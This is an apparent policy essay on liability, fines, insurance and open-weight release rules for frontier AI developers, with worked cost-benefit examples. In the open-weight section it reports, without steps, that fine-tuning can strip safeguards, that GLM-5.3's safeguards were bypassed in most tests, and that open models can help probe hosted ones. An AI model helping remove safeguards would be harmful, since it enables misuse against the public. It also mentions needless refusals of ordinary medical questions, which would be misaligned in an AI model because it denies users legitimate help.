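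The signature may become a formality. An executive can collect signed assurances from subordinates, who collect them from their own staff, until nobody feels responsible. Prosecutors also struggle to show what one person knew in a large organization, and nobody at GM or Boeing went to prison over the ignition switch or the 737 MAX.

The certificate should cover facts the officer can check, for example that nobody removed an unfavorable result from the report. The officer should face personal penalties only for knowing or reckless falsehoods about those facts, and the company should be liable for ordinary carelessness.

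### Fixed or scaled to revenue

A fixed fine is simple and predictable. But a fine large enough to deter a company with $50 billion in revenue could ruin one with $50 million. The three states protect small companies with a revenue threshold and a low maximum fine, but that maximum does little to deter large companies.

SB 1047 tied the fine to the cost of the computing used to train the model. This meant a large corporation would not be fined on revenue from unrelated businesses, but it also made the fine smallest for dangerous models that were cheap to train. Computing cost is also a poor guide to what a company earns by releasing a model early.

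Revenue is a better basis for penalties because it tracks what a company can afford, though a fast-growing developer may have high revenue and large losses. The EU's €15 million alternative also covers companies that sell very little. Suppose a laboratory raised $10 billion from investors, spent $500 million on a training run and gave the model's weights away. With almost no revenue, it could not owe SB 53's penalty, regardless of what it had promised or concealed. The EU could fine it up to €15 million. SB 1047 would have allowed a $50 million penalty, but normally only after the model had hurt someone.

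## Whether the prospect of liability makes developers careful enough

The maximum fines in the state laws are too small to change a large company's plans, so in the United States most of the financial pressure on a developer has to come from the damages it could owe after a disaster. These could reach billions of dollars, but they encourage care only if the developer expects to lose in court and has the money to pay.

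### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the standard economic comparison of lawsuits and safety rules, the Harvard economist Steven Shavell named four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for all the harm, whether it might escape a suit, and what each system costs to run.

Developers know more than officials about their own models, which is an argument for liability. A company that expects to pay for harm can choose precautions no regulator has thought of. But this advantage is smaller for catastrophic risk than for ordinary accidents, because the developer doesn't know the probability of a catastrophe either. Governments may also know more than developers about part of the problem, such as what terrorist groups are trying to build.

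The second factor favors regulation. A disaster that kills thousands of people could cost more than the developer owns.

The chance that developers will escape a suit also favors regulation. Victims would have to show which model the attacker used and that it made a difference, which is especially hard if the attacker ran downloaded weights. Many victims may also live abroad. Tran gives the example of a Southeast Asian company that builds a medical chatbot on an American open-weight model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a local court can probably deal with the company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

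Liability normally costs less to administer than regulation, because courts spend nothing on the many companies that never hurt anyone. Shavell (2012) adds that courts can examine a company's conduct in more detail than a regulator can, since they do it only after harm. The saving matters when there are millions of drivers to supervise, but much less when there are a few dozen frontier models and a single failure could cost more than many years of inspections.

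Shavell concluded that ordinary accidents should be left mainly to liability, while serious hazards to health or the environment need direct rules as well. On his four factors, frontier AI belongs with the serious hazards. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) found that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators make mistakes about risk and some injurers escape paying.

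### The judgment-proof problem

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) shows that liability gives people too little reason to be careful when they cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. A person with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the harm had been $30,000, so the other $70,000 gives that person no reason to be careful.

Companies have the same problem on a larger scale. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because it can lose only the $100 million. It might also spend too little on safety once the plant is running. For an AI developer, the equivalent mistakes are releasing a model that should be withheld and testing a model too little before release.

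In Shavell's model, a company with very few assets takes no care under strict liability, and care rises gradually with assets. Under negligence, care follows the same pattern until the company's assets reach a certain level, still too low to pay for all the harm, and then jumps to the full level the law requires. The jump occurs because meeting the standard frees the company from liability, whereas under strict liability more care only makes a payment less likely.

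### A $300 million decision

A hypothetical developer's new model has a 1% chance of causing $100 billion in harm, and another $300 million of safety work would reduce that chance to 0.2%. The work would cut the expected harm to the public from $1 billion to $200 million. Because that $800 million reduction is far more than the work costs, a court applying the Hand formula would require it.

Now suppose that victims could collect at most $10 billion from the developer and that their suit would succeed half the time. The work would then reduce the developer's expected damages from $50 million (1% × ½ × $10 billion) to $10 million. It would cost $300 million and save the developer $40 million, so the developer would skip it.

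The developer's expected saving from the work is the reduction in risk multiplied by the chance that a suit succeeds and the amount victims can collect. If the work reduces the risk by 0.8 percentage points and a suit has a 50% chance of succeeding, victims would have to be able to collect $75 billion for the saving to equal $300 million.

| Amount victims can collect | Chance a suit succeeds | What the safety work saves the developer | Worth $300 million to it? |
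|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 50% | $40 million | No |
| $10 billion | 100% | $80 million | No |
| $75 billion | 50% | $300 million | Break-even |
| $100 billion | 50% | $400 million | Yes |
| $100 billion | 100% | $800 million | Yes |

These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a developer that did the work would owe nothing if the court agreed it had done enough. The work would then save the full $50 million, and the break-even amount would fall to $60 billion. This is the stronger incentive Shavell described, but it is still too weak to make the work worthwhile for a developer with $10 billion.

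*On the Judgment Proof Problem*, a later paper, finds instead that strict liability produces more care than negligence when precautions cost money, as AI safety work does. In this example, however, subtracting the $300 million from the developer's assets hardly changes either figure.

Limited assets also distort the decision to release the model at all. Even with the safety work, the release costs society $500 million, of which $300 million is for the work and $200 million is expected harm. A model worth less than $500 million to society should not be released. But this developer can skip the work and expect to pay $50 million in damages, so it profits from releasing any model that earns more than $50 million.

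The example also assumes that the developer knows the odds. Suppose the developer could pay for all the damage and was certain to lose in court, but its managers believed the chance of disaster was 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 100. They would value the same proportional reduction in risk at $8 million. Increasing the developer's liability would not correct their mistake before the disaster happened.

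Very few companies could pay $75 billion. The 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill cost BP about $65 billion, spread over years, and BP was one of the largest companies in the world. The biggest technology groups might manage something similar. A young AI company may have a high valuation, but much of that reflects profits investors expect in the future, and it could vanish after a disaster, when victims need the money.

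### What was left of Character.AI

Character.AI let users talk to chatbots that played fictional characters. It was once valued at $1 billion, according to Harrison Dupré's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Several families sued it, alleging that its chatbots had encouraged teenagers to kill themselves or caused other psychological harm.

In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed in principle to settle several of these suits, according to *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026). ABC17 News counted five cases and reported that Character.AI's founders were also part of the agreement. The terms were not available at the time, and the amounts the families received still do not appear to be public.

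Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds," according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The operational problems alone were severe. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month as of August. In 2025, it spent $10 million a month on computing, while its monthly revenue never exceeded $5.3 million.

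At the December auction, the winning bidder offered just over $32 million "in cash and other valuable consideration" for the platform, the brand and the AI models, according to the company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reported that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million for a license to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims the company held.

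The two bids total about $52 million, roughly 5% of the old valuation. The company had more than $50 million in debt when it filed, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Anyone with an unsettled injury claim would normally be paid only after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy, and would share what was left with the other creditors. They probably could not pursue the new owner either, because the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed to sell the assets "free and clear" of claims as far as the law allows.

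By December 5, claimants had received nothing from the sale. The court had not yet approved it, and a hearing was scheduled for December 7 and 8. The company expected to complete the sale around the end of the month.

Character.AI is an imperfect example of a judgment-proof developer because the lawsuits contributed to its failure but it was losing money anyway, and the families who settled in January had also sued Google, which could pay. The case still shows how little of an AI company's valuation may be available to victims. A model that injured thousands of people would have produced claims many times larger than the $52 million.

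The lawsuits changed the company's behavior, but only after the deaths that led to them. In late 2025, under pressure from families and regulators, the company stopped letting users under 18 hold open-ended conversations with its chatbots.

### Reputation and investors

A developer can lose much more than a court can make it pay. Customers may leave, governments may cancel contracts and investors may refuse to provide more money, whether or not a lawsuit succeeds.

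In the example where the safety work costs $300 million, suppose the disaster would also destroy $40 billion of the company's future profits. The work reduces the chance of disaster by 0.8 percentage points, so it saves shareholders an expected $320 million in profits as well as the $40 million in damages, which is more than it costs. It would break even if the disaster destroyed $32.5 billion of profits. A developer with a very valuable business might therefore be careful even if it had few assets for victims to seize.

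The prospect of losing future profits after a disaster is the best answer to the judgment-proof argument, but it works only if the public connects the disaster with the developer and the managers care about those profits. A company that is running out of money, or expects a rival to overtake it, has less future profit to lose and may prefer to risk an early release.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, gives other reasons to doubt that market pressure makes developers careful enough. Customers can punish a company for products that hurt them, but they have less reason to punish it for harm to strangers. An accident would also hurt the company's competitors, as Three Mile Island hurt the whole nuclear industry. A developer that ignores its competitors' losses will spend too little on preventing accidents. Trout also expects overconfidence to be common in a young industry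 whose founders have succeeded partly by being optimistic.

Existing injury law deters developers to some extent. A statute that repeats the duty of reasonable care adds little to what victims can collect, though it may improve their chance of winning. In the example, doubling that chance raises the value of the safety work from $40 million to $80 million, which is still far too little to justify spending $300 million on it.

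### What happened to accident rates elsewhere

Evidence from other industries suggests that liability affects how careful people are, though the size of the effect varies widely. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) studied American states that had adopted no-fault laws, under which drivers claim from their own insurers and have a limited right to sue each other. They estimated that the reduction in liability increased road deaths by about 6%.

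The evidence from medicine is less consistent. *The Deterrent Effect of Tort Law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that patient safety in hospitals gradually got worse after five states capped some malpractice damages. But *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) compared patients who could sue military hospitals with active-duty soldiers, who could not, and found that hospitals spent about 5% less on the soldiers with no measurable harm to their health. This suggests that some of the extra care doctors give because of liability does not improve patients' health.

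The closest evidence on the judgment-proof problem comes from studies of pollution. A 1998 Supreme Court decision made it harder to hold some parent companies responsible for cleaning up after their subsidiaries. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, found that toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%, apparently because the subsidiaries invested less in pollution control. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, examined a Texas rule that required oil and gas producers to provide financial guarantees. Small producers became substantially cleaner or cut production, and most of the production they cut moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

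These results support Shavell's theory that companies take more care when they have more to lose, but the evidence is weaker for catastrophes. Drivers, doctors and oil producers have frequent accidents, so they and their insurers can learn from experience which precautions are worth taking. An AI developer would have to respond to the prospect of a lawsuit over a kind of catastrophe that has never happened. Even with long experience of fatal accidents, GM misjudged the dangers of its ignition switch and Boeing misjudged those of MCAS.

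### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, the law professor who criticized Illinois's SB 3444, has proposed punitive damages for developers whose models cause modest accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. The court would add these damages to compensation for the actual harm, to reflect the catastrophic risk the developer took. The developer would pay while it still had money, and other developers would have a reason to avoid near misses.

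Suppose the safety flaw in the $300 million example also has a 20% chance of causing a smaller accident that does $100 million in harm, and that the safety work would reduce that chance to 4%. If half the suits still succeed, damages of about $3.25 billion per accident would make the work worthwhile. The developer could pay that out of its $10 billion.

American courts would probably not award so much. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, the developer would pay $1 billion in total. Counting both kinds of accident, the safety work would then save it $120 million, which is three times the original $40 million but still less than half of what the work would cost.

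California allows punitive damages only for malice, oppression or fraud. Weil wants courts to be able to award them for catastrophic AI risks even without such wrongdoing, which would probably require legislation. Courts would also have to estimate how close an accident came to being a catastrophe, and expert witnesses' estimates would differ by a factor of 100 or more.

A more basic limit is that some disasters may not be preceded by smaller ones. A model that gives bad medical advice will injure many people before it kills thousands, but a terrorist who gets help from a model with a pathogen might succeed on the first attempt.

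### Strict liability

Under strict liability, victims would no longer have to prove carelessness. If that raised their chance of winning from 50% to 90%, the $300 million of safety work would save the developer $72 million instead of $40 million.

Strict liability also gives a developer a reason to look for precautions that no court or regulator knows about, because the developer pays for any harm that better precautions could have prevented. This is an advantage in a field with few established practices. But strict liability doesn't give the developer any more money to pay damages with, so on its own it would not change the decision in the example.

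### Compulsory insurance

Insurance could cover damages that the developer could not pay itself, and the premium would reflect the whole risk. If the developer had to insure against the full $100 billion, and half the suits would succeed, a fair premium would be $500 million without the safety work and $100 million with it. The work would cost $300 million and save $400 million in premiums, so the developer would do it.

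The developer, with assets of $10 billion, would not buy this policy voluntarily, because nine-tenths of the premium would cover harm it would never have to pay for. Shavell found that companies facing losses much larger than their assets will rationally buy too little insurance or none.

Compulsory insurance also encourages care only if the insurer can tell whether the developer is careful. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless developers the same premium, and safety work saves the developer nothing. The incentive is then weaker than with no insurance, because an uninsured developer risks losing its own $10 billion. Economists call this moral hazard. AI insurers would have trouble avoiding it, since there is no agreed way to measure catastrophic risk and a developer can change its model after buying the policy.

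Trout's 2025 paper on frontier AI is cautiously optimistic that insurers can reduce accidents, drawing on cases where they succeeded and cases where they failed. Good insurers inspect their customers, require precautions and pay for safety research. Bad ones set premiums too low to win business, or encourage customers to complete checklists and hide information. Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophic accidents that hurt people other than the customers, where market pressure is weakest. But he does not expect a suitable insurance market to develop without government help, because ordinary policies typically exclude such losses.

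Trout recommends requiring the major AI developers to insure against catastrophic risks only, preferably through a mutual, a single specialized insurer that they own together. A single insurer would not have to lower its standards to compete for customers, and the developers would have a reason to monitor each other because they would share the losses. A developer could not meet the requirement with a pure captive, an insurer it owns by itself, because nobody independent would be judging the risk. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which has an interest in such a requirement, although it did not fund the research.

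A mutual would still need enough money to cover a large loss. American nuclear operators buy about $500 million of private insurance for each site and must contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. Together these provide roughly $16 billion, and federal law generally limits the industry's liability to that amount. AI has far fewer leading developers to share a loss, and even $16 billion would be much less than the $75 billion in the example.

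A simpler alternative is to require every developer to have a minimum amount of assets before it can release a frontier model. Shavell (2005) warns in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such rules can exclude companies whose activities are worthwhile. A $75 billion minimum, for example, would exclude a careful developer with $2 billion but allow a careless one with $80 billion, even though the careless one might pose more danger.

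### Penalties before harm

A fine for skipping precautions can deter even if it is much smaller than the damages from a disaster, because the state can impose it without waiting for one. In the example, the developer needs another $260 million of incentive on top of the $40 million it would save in damages. If officials would discover the omission half the time, a fine of $520 million would be enough, and a company with $10 billion could pay it.

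SB 53's maximum penalty would have almost no effect. The EU's maximum penalty would be large enough to deter a company with $20 billion in turnover if the chance of discovery were one half, but not if it were one fifth.

Such a fine also requires a rule that the developer has broken, and SB 53 would not require the $300 million of work unless the developer had promised to do it. Without that promise, officials would have to decide beforehand that the work was necessary, and they could be wrong. Early fines therefore solve the problem of limited assets but give up some of liability's main advantage, which is that it lets the developer use its own knowledge to decide what work is necessary.

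### When liability goes too far

Developers capture only part of the benefit of their models. Suppose the model in the example would earn its developer $400 million before safety costs and give users another $2 billion in benefits beyond what they pay. After subtracting the cost of the safety work and the remaining expected harm, society would gain $1.9 billion. But a developer that had to pay for all the harm under strict liability would expect to lose $100 million, so it would not release the model.

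Under negligence, the same developer would do the $300 million of work, owe nothing for the remaining risk and release the model at a profit of $100 million. This is a good argument for a negligence standard, as long as courts can tell when a developer has done enough. If they can't, a cautious company may hold back useful models or add restrictions that look good in court but protect nobody, such as refusing ordinary medical questions.

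In the 1980s, for example, lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough drove several American manufacturers out of the market, although the vaccine saved far more people than it could have hurt. Congress responded in 1986 by restricting suits against the manufacturers and creating a no-fault compensation program, now financed by a tax on each dose.

Tran considers pooled funds of this kind for AI, since they could pay victims without a long dispute over which company was at fault, but questions whether the public should underwrite the risks of private technologies that lack the clear public benefit of vaccination. A fund would also do little to make developers careful if they all paid the same amount regardless of their safety record. Charging riskier developers more would help, but the fund would then have the same difficulty as an insurer in telling which developers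 are riskier.

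## Open-weight releases that cannot be recalled

Wrongly judging a model to be safe can do more damage when the developer publishes its weights, because the developer cannot withdraw the model after discovering the mistake. The developer is also less likely to pay for the damage, since victims of misuse may never be able to prove which model the attacker used.

### Why the same mistake costs more

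Suppose Beacon, the hypothetical developer, wrongly concludes that its model cannot help anyone attack a water system. If Beacon hosts the model, it can fix the problem once somebody notices and search its logs for people who exploited it, but it can do neither if it has published the weights.

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, nobody can recall the copies that other people have downloaded. Early drafts of SB 1047 would have allowed a court to order the weights deleted, but the order would not have removed the copies on strangers' computers.

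Open-weight models also have weaker safeguards than hosted ones. A hosted model usually has filters on requests and answers, as well as training to refuse dangerous requests. Only the training comes with the weights, and others can undo it. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) called the technical safeguards for open-weight models immature and reported that a little further training could reverse them. Tse and colleagues add that further training can also weaken safeguards by accident.

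Some researchers have tried to build sturdier safeguards by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, reported that this made models more resistant to tampering. But *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) attributes the apparent resistance to the mathematical form of the tested models, and suggests that the filtering may have contributed little or nothing. Tse and colleagues still regard filtering as one of the most durable defenses, but note that users can give the model the missing information. Developers cannot currently count on any safeguard to keep working after they release a model's weights.

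Few criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but Tse and colleagues point out that one skilled team can do it and upload the result for everyone else. The largest models still need expensive hardware, which keeps some people from running them. But attackers may also use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar hosted models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

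Beacon could publish a corrected version, but users would have to choose to install it, and an attacker would keep the old one. This matters because people often discover the most effective ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release.

### The value of waiting

Economists have studied irreversible decisions since the 1970s, at first in nature conservation. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered land that society could preserve or develop. Preserved land can be developed later, but development may destroy it permanently. If people will soon learn more about what the land is worth, preserving it has extra value, even for someone who is indifferent to risk. Economists call this quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

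A developer can publish a hosted model's weights later but cannot recall them once they are published. A yes-or-no safety test compares publishing with not publishing on today's evidence, so it leaves out the option of hosting the model now and deciding about the weights later.

In an invented example, publishing Beacon's weights would bring the public $1 billion in benefits. There is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability nobody has found, in which case publication would also cause $4 billion in harm. The expected harm is $400 million, so publishing now has an expected net benefit of $600 million, and the model passes the test.

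Beacon could instead host the model for six months while its own staff and outsiders study it. The delay would cost the public $100 million in benefits. Suppose the study is certain to reveal the dangerous ability if it exists, and hosting does no harm in the meantime. Beacon then has a 90% chance of publishing the weights, which gains the public $900 million, and a 10% chance of keeping them private, which gains the public nothing from them. The expected net benefit is $810 million, which is $210 million more than from publishing at once.

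The study might also miss the ability:

| Chance that six months of study reveals the ability | Expected net benefit of waiting | Better than publishing now ($600 million)? |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $810 million | Yes |
| 50% | $655 million | Yes |
| 20% | $562 million | No |

Waiting breaks even when the chance of discovery is about one in three. It is worthwhile only if people could learn something that might change the decision.

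Delaying the release may be against Beacon's own interests. It could lose users to a competitor in the meantime, while most of the benefit of avoiding a disaster would go to strangers.

### Two weeks' delay for GLM-5.3

The Chinese developer Z.ai introduced its GLM-5.3 model on August 14, 2026, but held back the weights because the model had become better than planned at finding security flaws, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Z.ai published the weights on August 28, after what it described as two additional weeks of safety evaluation, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). The license requires a security review only for organizations with over $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model as a service, so the requirement does not address criminal use.

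Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for Z.ai, present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, in which vetted security partners tested the model before the public could download it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), who work for Anthropic, a competitor, were much more critical in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. They reported on September 29 that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, though they acknowledged that the model could also help defenders. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, had published its own assessment of the model's hacking skills on September 17.

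Both assessments came too late to affect the release. If the testers could have done the same work on a hosted version, a delay of seven weeks instead of two would have given Z.ai both reports before it decided whether to publish the weights. Z.ai might still have published them, since it did so already knowing that the model's hacking skills had grown faster than expected.

### Suing over an open-weight model

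Suppose a criminal uses a modified copy of Beacon's open-weight model to take over a water treatment plant, and several people die. Their families sue Beacon for negligence in an American court.

They have to show that the attacker used Beacon's model. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, writes that this is harder with open weights because a developer can log only what people do through its API. Unless the police seize the attacker's computer or the attacker confesses, the claim will probably fail here. Developers can try to embed identifying marks in a model or its output, but Tse and colleagues note that these are harder to preserve once the weights are public. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the March 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have required developers of models without a safety determination to ensure,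 as far as reasonably possible, that harms could be traced to the model and its user.

Without logs, harm from an open-weight release is harder to trace, which gives developers a perverse incentive to choose the riskier kind of release. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence law partly offsets this incentive, since a jury can find that publishing the weights was itself careless. Strict liability does not offset it in this way.

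Courts have occasionally helped victims who could not identify the company responsible. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the California Supreme Court let people harmed by a drug recover from its manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. Those manufacturers had made essentially the same drug, whereas AI models differ in what they can do, so a court would probably refuse to divide liability among their developers by market share.

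If the families can identify the model, they have to prove that it made a material difference. Beacon will argue that the attacker could have used another model or ordinary hacking tools. If the families argue that Beacon should have trained the model to refuse more requests, Beacon can answer that the attacker would have removed that training too. Their better argument is that a careful developer would have kept the weights private or waited. But it is hard to persuade a court that releasing the weights at all was careless when open release has real benefits.

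The claim could also easily fail at this step, though judges sometimes relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it makes a particular kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects similar leniency to matter in lawsuits over AI-assisted cyberattacks, especially when there is strong evidence of carelessness.

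The attacker's crime is a less certain obstacle. Under a widely cited American rule, a crime does not excuse a defendant if the risk of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. In 2008, Florida's Supreme Court recognized that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and misuse. But courts have generally protected ordinary sales from liability, and do not expect car dealers to check whether customers have valid licenses. *Operational Agency* (2026) takes a middle position, in which a user's malicious prompt can break the chain of causation, but a developer that carelessly made an easily exploited tool may still share liability. If Beacon had mentioned water systems in its own risk assessment, the families would have a fair chance of overcoming this obstacle.

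Giving the model away would not protect Beacon. Choi argues in *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* that the supposed immunity of open-source developers relies on a discredited theory that charities need not pay for the harm they cause. But giving it away could matter in a product liability claim, because product liability rules cover commercial distribution. Ramakrishnan thinks they almost certainly don't apply to a release without a commercial motive.

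Beacon can also blame whoever modified the model. Ramakrishnan doubts that a court would hold a developer liable if a university carelessly adapted its model for medical diagnosis and the developer had no reason to expect this. The removal of safeguards is much easier to foresee, so the argument is weaker for Beacon. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) notes that a contract can determine whether the original developer or the modifier bears the liability. A contract is little help if an anonymous stranger made the changes.

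Even a strong claim may be worthless if the developer cannot pay damages or is abroad. An American court may lack jurisdiction over a foreign company that only posted a file online, and a court in the company's own country may refuse to enforce an American judgment. This gap is serious because the two open models that IT之家 listed as joint leaders in August, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, are both Chinese.

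These obstacles multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the families have these chances, each assuming that they have succeeded so far:

- 30% of identifying the model
- 50% of proving that it mattered
- 60% of overcoming the argument about the attacker's crime
- 80% of overcoming the argument about the modification
- 50% of collecting the money

People harmed by the model have a 3.6% overall chance of recovering damages, so the developer expects to pay less than 4 cents for each dollar of harm. Liability therefore gives it almost no financial reason to delay publication.

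### The case for open release

Open weights let outsiders find problems that the developer missed or hid. Defenders can also adapt an open-weight model to their own systems without depending on a few large companies. A developer could preserve some of these benefits by giving the weights only to vetted researchers, but it would then control who can examine the model for problems.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restricting open weights is misdirected, because customers can also do further training on many hosted models, which can remove safeguards. That is a good reason to control such training on hosted models too. But the developer of a hosted model can monitor the training and cut off the customer.

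The strongest argument against waiting is that one more open-weight model may add little risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* reports that in 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, though it recommended building the capacity to monitor the risks and act on them. Suppose, in the invented example, that attackers could cause 80% of the harm with models already available. Publishing Beacon's weights would then add at most $800 million in harm, less than the $900 million in benefits that remain after a delay. Beacon should therefore publish even if the study finds the dangerous ability, so waiting for the study would waste $100 million.

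This argument depends on an honest comparison with what is already available. Tse and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk can accumulate across releases. If every developer treats the last release as the new baseline, each can truthfully call its own contribution small while the total keeps growing.

Broad liability could also discourage universities and small companies from publishing models. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* warns that such reforms would deter open development, and criticizes proposals in Congress that would make it a crime to upload or download some open models. A stricter rule could still exempt nearly every university by applying only above a threshold of 10^26 operations. In a statement to the Senate, Mackenzie Arnold suggested applying strict liability for failing to secure model weights only to the largest developers,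 or offering a safe harbor.

### What SB 53 and the EU Code require

Neither SB 53 nor the EU's Code of Practice makes a developer wait between finishing its safety assessment and publishing the weights.

SB 53 is unclear about what a developer must do when it hosts a model first and publishes the weights later. The act requires a transparency report for a new or substantially modified model, and the same weights offered for download are arguably neither. However, its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to copy or modify, so a large developer would probably have to repeat the pre-release review in its framework. It might also have to correct its old report if that report described filters that will not protect the downloaded copies.

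The EU Code handles this case better. A provider must update its Model Report when its reasons for considering the risk acceptable no longer hold, and publishing the weights would undermine any reasons based on filters or account bans. The provider should therefore reassess the risk before publication. The Code also calls for safeguards that suit the way the provider distributes the model. It mentions initially withholding the weights as one possible safeguard, but leaves the length of any delay to the provider. The EU's exemptions for open-source models do not remove these duties for a model with systemic risk.

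### Four ways to tighten the rules

A legislature could set a stricter standard for publishing weights without requiring anyone's approval. For example, it could require reasonable care for hosted models and reasonable assurance for open weights. Before publishing weights, the developer would have to test a version of the model without safeguards and conclude it was safe enough. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend lower danger thresholds for open-weight models. The stricter standard would reflect what attackers can obtain, but the developer would still interpret its own tests, and some harmless models would stay private because nobody could produce enough evidence that they were safe.

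A stricter standard could also correct a perverse incentive that Arnold identified. If the law punishes developers when thieves steal their weights but leaves publication unrestricted, a developer can avoid the penalty by publishing the weights.

Another option is to require developers to host a model for, say, three to six months before releasing its weights. This would be easy to enforce because officials would only need to check two dates, and it would produce new evidence instead of relying on the developer's confidence on release day. Outside testers would need access to a version without safeguards, since the filters on a hosted model can hide what the weights alone can do. Developers would also lose time to foreign competitors that ignored the rule, and the delay would no longer protect anyone once those competitors had published equally capable weights.

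Compulsory liability insurance, arranged before publication, would guarantee victims some money, but only if the developer is legally liable. Even with payment guaranteed, the families' overall chance of compensation would be only 7.2%. A fair premium for the $400 million of expected harm in the invented example would therefore be about $29 million, too little to make Beacon wait. An insurer also cannot monitor copies it doesn't know about. Insurance would work better if it paid victims without proof of fault, though victims would still have to identify the model.

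Ramakrishnan suggests a different change to liability. If a developer carelessly caused a catastrophe after skipping a precaution that a comparable developer had used, it could owe extra damages, and its officers could be personally liable. Victims would only need to show that the omission was plausibly a cause. If most developers hosted their models before publishing the weights, a company that didn't would take a greater legal risk.

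The hosted period is the best of these options for the most capable models because it doesn't rely on the developer being right on release day or on victims winning a lawsuit. It should end automatically unless testing reveals a serious danger, so that it doesn't become an approval requirement. Models clearly weaker than existing open ones should be exempt, since delaying them would withhold their benefits from the public and prevent very little harm.
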